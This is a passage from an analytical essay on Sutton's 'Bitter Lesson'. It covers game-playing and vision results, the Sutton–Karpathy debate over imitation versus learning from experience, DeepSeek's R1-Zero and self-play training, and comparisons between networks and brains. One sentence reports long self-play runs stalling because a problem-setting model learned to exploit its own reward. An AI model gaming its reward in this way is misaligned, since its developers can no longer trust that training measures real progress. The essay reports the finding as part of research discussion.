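| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days' training | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | Won 91.2% |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | Won 61% |

The AlphaGo Zero team also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. This network played better than the self-taught one at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours. Because the two networks had the same design, this comparison is more informative than any of the scores above, and it is good evidence that in Go, imitating people limits how strong a program can get. The 89–11 result is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.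 AlphaGo Master used the same learning method but started from human games and also had hand-made features, so either could have held it back.

The chess match is harder to interpret because the programs ran on different hardware. Stockfish had 44 ordinary processor cores, while AlphaZero also had four chips designed for neural networks. But AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It made up for the smaller search by judging each position much better. If any chess result supports neural networks, it is AlphaZero's win rather than Deep Blue's.

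*Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. It was general across three board games, all with exact rules and a clear winner, and it could lose a few million practice games without harm. It also needed thousands of chips to generate the practice games.

### Speech, vision and translation

In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and learn from recordings how likely each state is to follow another. According to Sutton, the statistical methods won and, over the following decades, took over the whole field of language processing.

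Neural networks came to dominate speech recognition much later. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft used a deep network to transcribe telephone conversations and cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. The system they beat had also learned from data, and they still combined their network with a hidden Markov model.

Vision is a better example of a network beating hand-built knowledge. In the ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton got 15.3% of the photographs wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The runner-up described images using features that people had designed, such as the directions of edges in each small patch, and learned only how to get from those features to a category.

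Machine translation, which Sutton doesn't discuss, followed a similar course. Early programs applied dictionaries and grammar rules written by experts. Statistical systems, which learned matching phrases from translated documents, later replaced many of them. In 2016 Google reported that its new neural system made 60% fewer errors on average than its phrase-based statistical system, as judged by people comparing translations of short, simple sentences.

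In speech and translation, systems that learned from data had already replaced much of the hand-built knowledge before deep networks arrived, so the deep networks beat an older kind of learning. These two cases are good evidence for learning from data in general, but the early contests with hand-built systems don't show whether the learner has to be a neural network.

### Measuring the lesson

Sutton's essay gives examples but no measurements. Thompson and colleagues measured part of what it claims by comparing the strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power the programs used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, enough to turn an even match into one where the stronger side takes about 80% of the points. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. In Go, the gain was almost the same, at 246 points,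 but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation.

They found similar patterns outside games. In American weather forecasting, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with three-day temperature forecasts that were more accurate by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. Computing power was also strongly related to performance in protein folding, though they had only five systems to compare.

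These figures can overstate the effect of computing power, because programming ideas improved over the same decades and the correlation includes some of their effect. Thompson and colleagues recognize that their statistics can't establish cause and effect, and rely for that on engineers' own tests, such as running a forecast for longer to see if it gets better. As evidence that ideas matter too, they cite a finding that a modern chess program running on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware.

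The study also doesn't compare hand-built knowledge with learning. Most chess programs of that period scored positions using hand-made features, and the weather forecasts came from solving physical equations that scientists had written down. Both kept improving as computers got faster. This supports Sutton's view that more computation improves performance, but it is harder to reconcile with his view that human knowledge gets in the way, because here knowledge and computation worked well together.

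A proper test would vary both built-in knowledge and computation on one task, and check whether the program with less knowledge eventually overtakes the one with more. AlphaZero's Go match against AlphaGo Zero comes fairly close. AlphaGo Zero had used the board's symmetry to get eight training positions out of each one. AlphaZero did not, because chess and shogi lack that symmetry, but it still won 61% of the games. Other details of the training also changed, so the match is only a partial test.

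Thompson and colleagues also found that the lesson is expensive to follow, because each equal step in performance needed ten times as much computing power as the one before. This was affordable while computation kept getting cheaper, but would become much less so if prices stopped falling. Nielsen expected the price of computation to fall more slowly, but thought it could still drop by a further factor of a million over a few decades.

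### Brooks's reply

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* that successful AI still depended on human ingenuity, which had moved into the design of the networks, the training data and the chips. He called it "sleight of hand" to present the result as a triumph of computation over human knowledge.

Brooks's main example is the convolutional network, the type that won the ImageNet competition. In an ordinary layer, a unit that takes in a picture of 100 × 100 pixels needs 10,000 weights, and what it learns about a cat in the top left corner doesn't help it detect one in the bottom right. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the whole picture. A 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights and can detect the same pattern anywhere. The network doesn't have to learn that objects can appear in different places, because its designers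 built that knowledge in. Brooks thinks that making the network learn this would require many times more computation for training.

Brooks also mentions a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognize red in different lights. He concludes that designers should build in this ability to recognize colours. The example is weaker than the one about convolution, because it doesn't show that the network couldn't have learned the ability with more training.

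Some results from AlphaGo Zero support Brooks. Its team trained the old and new network designs on the same games and compared them. Switching to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to what it receives, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions added about 600 more. At the average rate that Thompson and colleagues found for Go, gaining 1,200 points through computing power alone would take nearly five tenfold increases. This conversion is rough because the rate comes from other programs. Design improvements have continued to save computation since then. According to *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with a roboticist who rebuilt AlphaGo, the open-source project KataGo had by 2020 cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go program by a factor of 40.

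But residual networks, which researchers developed to recognize images, are not knowledge about Go. Sutton leaves room for this kind of ingenuity in his essay, where he asks researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". Brent Buckner, an Econlib reader, likewise wrote in February 2026 that a better general learning algorithm in no way refutes the lesson. He was replying to an article that argued human insight had moved into shaping and steering learning systems.

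Convolution is a harder case for Sutton. He lists space and symmetry among the things researchers should not build in, but praises modern vision networks for using only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is itself a simple idea about space. On the most charitable reading, he is describing a trend in which each generation of systems has less built in than the last.

Later work supports that reading. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a transformer-based vision network that lacked most of convolution's built-in structure. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when they trained it on about 1.3 million images, but as well or better when they pretrained it on about 300 million. So the structure wasn't necessary, but matching convolutional networks without it took a couple of hundred times as many images.

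Not every field has the data that learned systems need. *Spiers Memorial Lecture* (2024) makes this point about chemistry, where each new measurement may require a real experiment. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on certain calculations in particle physics that are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but work once researchers build in the right symmetries. *The Bitter Lesson* implies that this advantage should fade as data and computing power grow. It may, but a chemist with a few hundred measurements has good reason to use what chemists already know.

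*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's lesson but argues that systems should still specialize. In its example, the designers of a protein-folding system will need to know less and less about proteins, but the system will still do better if it works only on protein folding.

Sutton has since expressed a view close to Brooks's. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it has seen but does nothing to make that solution generalize well to new ones. When a network does generalize well, he said, it is because "the researchers did it" by adjusting the system until it worked. Both men agree that people still do much of the work. They disagree about whether this is a temporary weakness of current methods or a permanent feature of building intelligent machines,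 and past contests can't settle that.

### Whether language models are an example

In the same interview, Sutton said that search and learning "have just totally won" against methods that draw on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they relied only on general principles, and called the knowledge-based methods "strong".

Sutton was less sure where language models belong. They use enormous amounts of computation, in line with his lesson, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of systems built on human knowledge being surpassed. When Patel suggested that such a system could start from a language model, Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge had always been possible but in practice had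 always turned out badly.

AlphaGo Master is the obvious precedent, since it started from human games and then lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them. But Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch, because a computer can play any game to the end and know for certain who won. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Gary Marcus had raised a similar objection to Sutton's own examples, arguing that games, object classification and speech recognition are closed-ended, while common sense is not. Language models now handle many open-ended questions well, which greatly weakens that objection, but only if learning from human text counts as learning in Sutton's sense.

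Sutton's views also make it hard to use his essay against animal-style intelligence. He told Patel that a scientist who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top. He wants researchers to stop writing down what minds know and instead reproduce how animals learn it.

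## Where the knowledge in a network comes from

Language models perform well without having lived as animals do, but they learned from the writing of people who had. If their abilities come from that writing, their success may show little about whether capable systems need animal-style intelligence, because people used that kind of intelligence to produce the writing. Sutton and Karpathy took opposite sides on this in autumn 2025, and Patel argued with each of them.

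### Sutton's case against imitation

Sutton told Patel that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, and that mimicking people is different from having such a model. A model of the world lets you predict what will happen if you do something, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say.

His alternative is an agent that acts, senses what follows and adjusts, all through its life. It has a policy for choosing actions, a way of perceiving its situation, a transition model that predicts the consequences of its actions, and a value function that estimates how well things are going. The value function learns by temporal difference learning, which Sutton helped to invent:

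new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + γ × next estimate − old estimate)

Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a knight, and then estimates it at 0.7. There is no reward yet, so with γ set to 1 the bracket is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises to 0.52. Long before the game ends, the same 0.2 also makes the program more likely to play that capture again.

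Sutton argues that language models have no ground truth to learn from, because nothing in an ordinary conversation establishes what the model should have said. For his agent, the right action is the one that brings reward, and a prediction is right if the predicted event happens. He rejects the common view that pretraining gives a network useful prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth and he thinks a language model has no truth to guess at.

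Patel objected that predicting the next token, and updating when the guess is wrong, is exactly what Sutton was asking for. Sutton answered that the next token is something the model itself should output, so it is an action and not the world's response to one. But pretraining text also includes other people's replies and reports of what happened. To continue "I dropped the glass on the stone floor and it", a network has to predict the outcome correctly, or at least the outcome people usually report. So text does contain second-hand evidence about consequences. The network can't drop a glass to see what happens, and learns only from experiments that other people did and wrote down.

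Sutton also said that language models are never surprised, because an unexpected reply doesn't change them. He is right about the weights, which normally stay fixed after release. But Patel pointed out that a model working on a maths problem will sometimes write that its approach is wrong and start again, so it can change course within a single conversation. Sutton repeated his claim, and Karpathy later wrote that Sutton hadn't fully reacted to the point.

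### Whether intelligence requires goals

Sutton likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He doesn't consider predicting the next token a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence which token comes next. He told Patel that without goals, you are "just a behaving system".

Patel replied that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and did seem to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton accepted that it can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was a special case, because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. Accepting that a model can have such a goal is still a large concession, because it means that the lack of a goal comes from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning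 can supply one wherever the result can be scored.

McCarthy's definition supports the animal side less than it might seem to. Sutton calls the reward "arbitrary". For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it may be nuts. So even if intelligence requires a goal, it doesn't require hunger or fear. Someone who dislikes the definition can also say that a pure predictor that answers medical questions well is a capable system, whether or not we call it intelligent.

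It is still a factual question whether a system that only imitates will miss things that a system pursuing a goal would find. In Go, the imitating system did miss things, since DeepMind's self-taught network beat the one trained to imitate people.

### Children and seal hunters

Patel suggested that children begin by imitating people and learn from experience later. Sutton disagreed strongly, saying that infants wave their hands and move their eyes about without anyone showing them how. He said that squirrels get no schooling, and that supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct action, doesn't happen in nature.

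In *Animals vs Ghosts*, an essay about the interview, Karpathy (2025) agrees with him on this narrow point. An animal may watch a demonstration, but nothing forces it through the correct movements. The closest example Karpathy can think of is a parent holding a child's hand around a spoon, whereas pretraining guides the network this way at every token.

Patel's better example came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live by hunting seals in the Arctic, you have to know how to make bait, find a seal and process the meat so that it doesn't poison you. Nobody could reason all this out alone. Each generation copies its elders, perhaps with small changes, and the knowledge builds up. Sutton accepted the whole account but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

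Sutton gave no reason for thinking culture's contribution small, except that we were animals before we had language. We can't infer from that order how much each part contributes. Patel had already remarked that no other animal can go to the Moon, and culture seems to explain most of how we got there. Sutton may still be right that culture couldn't have started without the older kinds of learning.

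The seal hunters also illustrate why a language model's dependence on other people's discoveries doesn't by itself show that it lacks intelligence. A person who grew up without anyone to copy would be helpless on the ice, but we don't conclude that hunters lack intelligence because they learned from others.

### A zebra's head start

Karpathy disagrees with Sutton mainly about animals. A newborn zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes. If it began by twitching its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learning program does before training, it "wouldn't get very far at all". He thinks much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and that the rest adjusts something powerful that was already there. Zador had made the same point using colts, which walk within hours, and spiders, which can hunt from birth.

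A network with billions of weights needs a starting point too. Developers aren't going to re-run evolution, so they pretrain the network on data from the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution".

Karpathy had learned this in practice at OpenAI, where he worked on an early agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he recalls that an agent pressing keys at random gets a reward so rarely that it never learns. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, and the agents are far more competent. Human text may not be the only solution, but an agent trained without it needs some other way to get rewards often enough to learn.

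AlphaZero did start from random weights, and Karpathy's answer is that Go is a simple, closed environment, "a harder version of tic tac toe".

The zebra example shows that a learner in a messy world needs a good start, but not that imitation is a good way to get one. Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm that ran on quadrillions of individuals, with the number of offspring as the reward. The zebra's head start therefore came from consequences, which is where Sutton says knowledge should come from. Sutton doesn't object to head starts as such. He told Patel that digital minds could copy what one of them had learned into the next, and that this would matter much more than learning from people.

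### How much a genome can hold

Patel objected to Karpathy's comparison for a different reason. Evolution has to pass everything through DNA, which is far too small to describe a brain. He concluded that evolution gives an animal the algorithm for finding knowledge, and that pretraining gives a network the knowledge itself.

The figures behind Zador's estimate of the brain's wiring show how large the gap is. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each one carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel said three gigabytes, which is about four times too much.) A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections. Specifying where one connection goes means picking out one neuron among 100 billion, and that takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. The full list would need

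10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A small worm doesn't have this problem. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of its possible connections has only 302² ≈ 91,000 entries, and its genome could store that easily.

Language models inherit much more information than humans do. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, and every copy of the model gets all of them. At one byte per weight, they hold about 900 times the capacity of the human genome. Patel is therefore right that the two kinds of inheritance differ greatly in quantity.

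But his conclusion about knowledge goes too far. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine without ever having met a fox, which is knowledge about the world, even if it takes few bits. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how much skill can be compressed into a small genome. They took a network of about 600,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits and trained a second network, with about 2,000 weights, to act as its genome. The small network received the labels of two units and returned the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the large network and compressing its weights with the small one.

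A large network built from this "genome" recognized 94% of new digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. Shuffling its weights reduced the score to chance, so the skill depended on the particular pattern of connections. With 1,038-fold compression, the network still recognized 79%.

The compressed networks started ahead but then learned at the ordinary rate, and the one optimized for digits was slower than a blank network at learning to recognize clothes. In a harder experiment, however, reusing only the early layers of a compressed image network did help with a new task. In this simplified version of evolution, the genome mostly passed on knowledge rather than a better way of learning, which is the opposite of Patel's suggestion. Real genomes may do both. Because the experiment used gradient descent instead of natural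 selection, it shows what a small genome could carry but not how evolution would produce it.

Karpathy replied to Patel that pretraining gives a network both facts and general methods, such as the ability to learn a new pattern from examples in its input. He suspects that the facts hold networks back by making them rely too much on memory, and he would like to remove most of the facts and keep a "cognitive core". If he is right, the valuable part of pretraining is the part that most resembles what Patel says evolution provides.

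### Language models as cultural technology

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and three colleagues think comparing AI models with animals is a mistake. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), they group language models with writing, print, libraries and markets, which all let people use information that other people gathered. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A language model similarly loses detail when it condenses a huge body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly using what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote.

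Farrell and colleagues agree with Henrich that learning from others may be the secret of human success, but they add that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". Someone had to discover which parts of the seal were safe to eat before others could learn it. People and other animals can act on a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and set themselves new goals, and cultural technologies pass on the results. A later paper, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

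This seems to deserve wide agreement as an account of where the knowledge in a pretrained network came from, and Karpathy's "statistical distillation of humanity's documents" is nearly the same idea. It is less convincing as a limit on what the networks can become, because language models, unlike libraries, get better at mathematics by attempting problems and checking their answers. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that more data and computing power won't change this. But they allow that a future artificial system could find out the truth for itself, so the dispute is partly about when a language model with further training stops being only a language model.

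### What R1-Zero learned by itself

The best-documented early case of such training is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company took the pretrained base of DeepSeek-V3 and applied reinforcement learning directly, without first showing it worked solutions to copy. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each one a reward for being correct and another, with the same weight, for putting its reasoning in the required place on the page. Training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

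advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and each answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely, including the tokens in any mistaken steps. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because minutes of work yield a single number.

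It still worked very well. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its answers got longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one stage it suddenly started using "wait" much more often while reconsidering a step.

If all 16 answers are wrong, however, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds sometimes, and this one was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this data contained a great deal of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, which let the model produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to choose among. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

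People also supplied much of the rest. DeepSeek's training problems included 26,000 mathematics questions of the kind found in exams and competitions, each with a reference answer. The company left out proofs because it had no reliable way to mark them.

DeepSeek's experience in turning R1-Zero into a product favours Sutton. The company first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. The resulting model followed instructions better than R1-Zero but scored lower on AIME, at only 59%, and needed further training to recover the loss. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples. Even so, the result illustrates that sounding like a person and solving problems are separate aims.

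### Whether the ability was there all along

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2025) tested how much reinforcement learning had added to base models. They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has a chance p of success on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 2% chance on each try will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128.

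The trained models did much better than the base models when both had one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds. For one 32-billion-weight model, the base version was about 9% ahead of the trained version on a set of science and mathematics problems at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Training had made the models much more reliable but had slightly narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

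*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a much smaller model. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 problems that the base model had gotten wrong, but the base model also solved all 29 when it had 64 tries. However, much longer training did produce a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

Other work puts more weight on that kind of improvement. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by making simple skills reliable enough to combine. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete the solution 36% of the time. In a sense the base model already had the ability, but Yue and colleagues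 themselves note that a program choosing tokens at random would also find every solution eventually. Calling an ability "already present" is therefore meaningful only if you say how many attempts you allow.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its ability. I think this is the fairest reading. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows one way to extend what a model can do. A stronger teacher gives a little help on problems the model always fails, so that some attempts succeed and can be reinforced.

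Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's answers extended the range of problems a model could solve. For these models, then, imitation added new methods, while trial and error mainly selected among ones they already had. The reverse happened in Go, where the self-taught network surpassed the one trained by imitation.

### Taking away the problems, and then the text

Developers have since tried to remove the human-written problems as well. In R-Zero, one copy of a language model sets problems and another solves them. The setter aims for problems at the limit of the solver's ability, since the solver learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), R-Zero and a similar system, Absolute Zero, use no human tasks, but both start from a pretrained model.

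They are also fragile. The survey describes collapse as the default unless designers control what enters the training set and tie the reward to something real. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) mentions work that attributes stalls in long runs to a problem setter that had learned to exploit its own reward. In Go, the rules prevent this because they determine who has won. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tasks in ordinary language often have no such reliable check. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, but warns that careful filtering is still essential.

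The most radical attempt also removes the pretraining text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) had one network search for computer programs whose output would be useful training data for another. Neither network trained on natural data, yet the second network's predictions on several natural datasets improved steadily and predictably as self-play increased. This is the cleanest evidence so far that some of what pretraining provides doesn't have to come from people. Cowsik and colleagues call it an initial proof of concept, and better prediction is much less than the ability to hold a conversation or do a job.

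| System | Starting point | Source of problems or data | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random weights | Its own games | Rules of the game, from people |
| R1-Zero | Model pretrained on human text | Mostly people | Reference answers and software tests |
| R-Zero | Model pretrained on human text | The model itself | A reward its designers chose |
| Cowsik and colleagues' learner | No natural data | Programs found by self-play | How useful the data is for learning |

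A network could not learn what seals eat from anything in the last row. Facts like that depend on how the world happens to be, so computation cannot produce them without outside evidence. That evidence could be human writing, recordings from cameras and instruments, or the machine's own experiments. However, a network might in principle discover general methods of reasoning from games and programs alone.

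So the claim that capable systems need animal intelligence holds mainly as a description of how people have produced them. Today's general-purpose language models first learned from a record that people made over thousands of years. The experiments with less human data make it doubtful that this start is strictly necessary, but nobody has yet built a comparable system without it. None of this settles how the trained networks work internally, which could be very much like a brain or hardly like one at all.

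## How far trained networks resemble brains

The argument from success assumes that neural networks work without the mechanisms of animal cognition. Engineers built in few such mechanisms, but training may have produced some. Neuroscientists can check this by comparing recordings of brain activity with the activity inside a network.

### Dopamine and reward prediction

The closest match so far involves temporal difference learning, the method Sutton's agent uses to correct its estimate of how well things are going. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued that the method's error term describes the firing of certain dopamine-releasing neurons in a monkey's midbrain. Dopamine is a chemical that affects how other neurons respond and how their connections change.

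When an untrained monkey touched a piece of apple or received a drop of juice, most of its dopamine neurons fired a short burst. The monkey then learned to earn juice by reaching for a lever when a small light came on. After several days of training, the neurons fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its usual rate exactly when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, though nothing else had happened in between.

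A signal for reward wouldn't behave like this, but a signal for errors in predicting reward would. In temporal difference learning,

error = reward + γ × next prediction − current prediction

Each prediction estimates the total reward still to come. Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 1, and the light comes on at moments the monkey can't predict. After training, the prediction is 0 before the light, 1 during the wait and 0 again once the time for juice has passed.

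| Moment | First trial | Trained, juice arrives | Trained, no juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Monkey waits | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Juice is due | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The +1s correspond to the bursts and the −1 to the dip. Later experiments also fit the formula. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, a late reward produces a dip when it was expected and a burst when it arrives.

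Sutton and Andrew Barto based the method partly on experiments with animals, so engineers and evolution didn't arrive at the idea entirely separately. But those experiments were about behaviour, so the match with individual neurons was still a discovery.

The match has limits. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, pointed out that dopamine neurons fire very little at rest, so their firing can rise much more for a better-than-expected outcome than it can fall for a worse one. Schultz and colleagues also noted that the signal carries only one number. That number doesn't specify what was good, so an animal that learned from it alone might approach food when it was thirsty.

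A more recent problem concerns the order of learning. If the monkey's wait is split into two steps and each error changes a prediction by half the error, then after two trials the prediction just before the juice is already 0.75, while the prediction just after the light is only 0.25. A missing reward should therefore produce a clear dip before the light produces much of a burst. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports the reverse. The response to the cue appeared after about 25 trials without a reward, and the dips only after about 107. A modified theory in which animals learn the timing of a reward later might still fit. For now, the formula describes a trained animal better than it describes the learning process.

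Some very capable systems learn without using each prediction to correct the one before it. AlphaGo Zero compared its estimates with the final result of each game, and R1-Zero compared the score of each finished answer with the average score for a group of answers to the same question. This part of animal learning therefore isn't necessary for playing Go or solving competition mathematics.

### Predicting the visual cortex

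Vision researchers look for resemblance by showing the same pictures to a brain and a network. In monkeys they usually record with electrodes. In people they mostly use fMRI, which tracks blood flow, or EEG and MEG, which pick up electrical and magnetic signals outside the head. They then try to predict each recorded response from the activity of the units in one layer of the network:

predicted response = w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + … + constant

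Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, did this for more than 600 networks and eight sets of recordings. They fitted the weights on some of the pictures, with a penalty for large weights, and predicted the responses to the rest. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, divided by the highest correlation that noise in the recordings allows. For example, a correlation of 0.6 with a maximum of 0.8 gives a score of 0.75. In one comparison, scores ranged from about 0.25 for a set of EEG recordings to 0.80 for electrode recordings from monkeys.

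This line of research grew quickly soon after the ImageNet result of 2012. Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained only to recognize objects predicted the responses of neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, better than a network trained directly on recordings of those responses. For several years, networks that were better at recognizing objects also predicted brain responses better.

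*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that this trend reversed at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The best networks at that point explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outscored people on one version of ImageNet, fitted the monkey neurons no better than a small network from 2019. However, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between accuracy and brain fit across 594 vision networks. Gokce and colleagues found that brain fit rose and then levelled off.

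These results conflict less than they seem to. A steep rise in similarity to brains among weak networks can produce a positive correlation overall, regardless of the trend among strong ones, and all three studies found that the gains in similarity shrink or vanish among the most accurate networks. So learning to see well makes a network somewhat more like a brain, but further improvement in accuracy doesn't make it much more so.

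Given enough training, networks can also develop brain-like responses without a brain-like design. After very little training, CORnet-S, which imitates some features of the visual system, matched brain responses well, while transformers matched them poorly. But transformers trained on enough pictures could match them better than CORnet-S did.

### Texture, shape and tiny changes

Even a network that fits brain recordings well may recognize objects by different clues than people do. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures whose shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96% of the time. By the same measure, ResNet-50's answers matched the shape only 22% of the time. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, trained here on ImageNet.

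The cause was mainly the training data. Geirhos and colleagues retrained the same network on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue, and it then chose the shape 81% of the time. Later networks narrowed the gap without repainting. ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer that Google described in 2023, chose the shape 87% of the time. That same year, Priyank Jaini and colleagues turned the image generator Imagen into a classifier, and it chose the shape 99% of the time, slightly more often than people do.

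Networks also make errors when someone changes a picture in ways that people can't see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described these adversarial images in 2013. In a later example, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues started with a photograph that a network was 57.7% confident showed a panda. The researchers calculated the slope of the error for every pixel, as training does for every weight, and changed each pixel's value by less than 1% in the direction that increased the error. The picture still looked like a panda to people, but the network was now 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon.

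Researchers haven't closed this gap. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks to resist such changes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures. Their best network got 74% right under attack, while the best ordinary networks get nearly 100% right on unaltered pictures. But they estimated that people would get only about 90% of the altered pictures right, because some of the changes alter what the picture shows. By that estimate, the network was only about 16 percentage points behind people.

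Linsley and colleagues found evidence that the most accurate networks are moving away from human vision in other respects. They asked people to mark the parts of photographs that helped them recognize an object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. The best match came from a network trained to resist adversarial changes. More accurate networks matched people less well and often relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts that people had marked, they also predicted the activity of monkey neurons better. The difference therefore comes from what ordinary training rewards, not from a limit on what networks can learn.

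### Good fits without shared mechanisms

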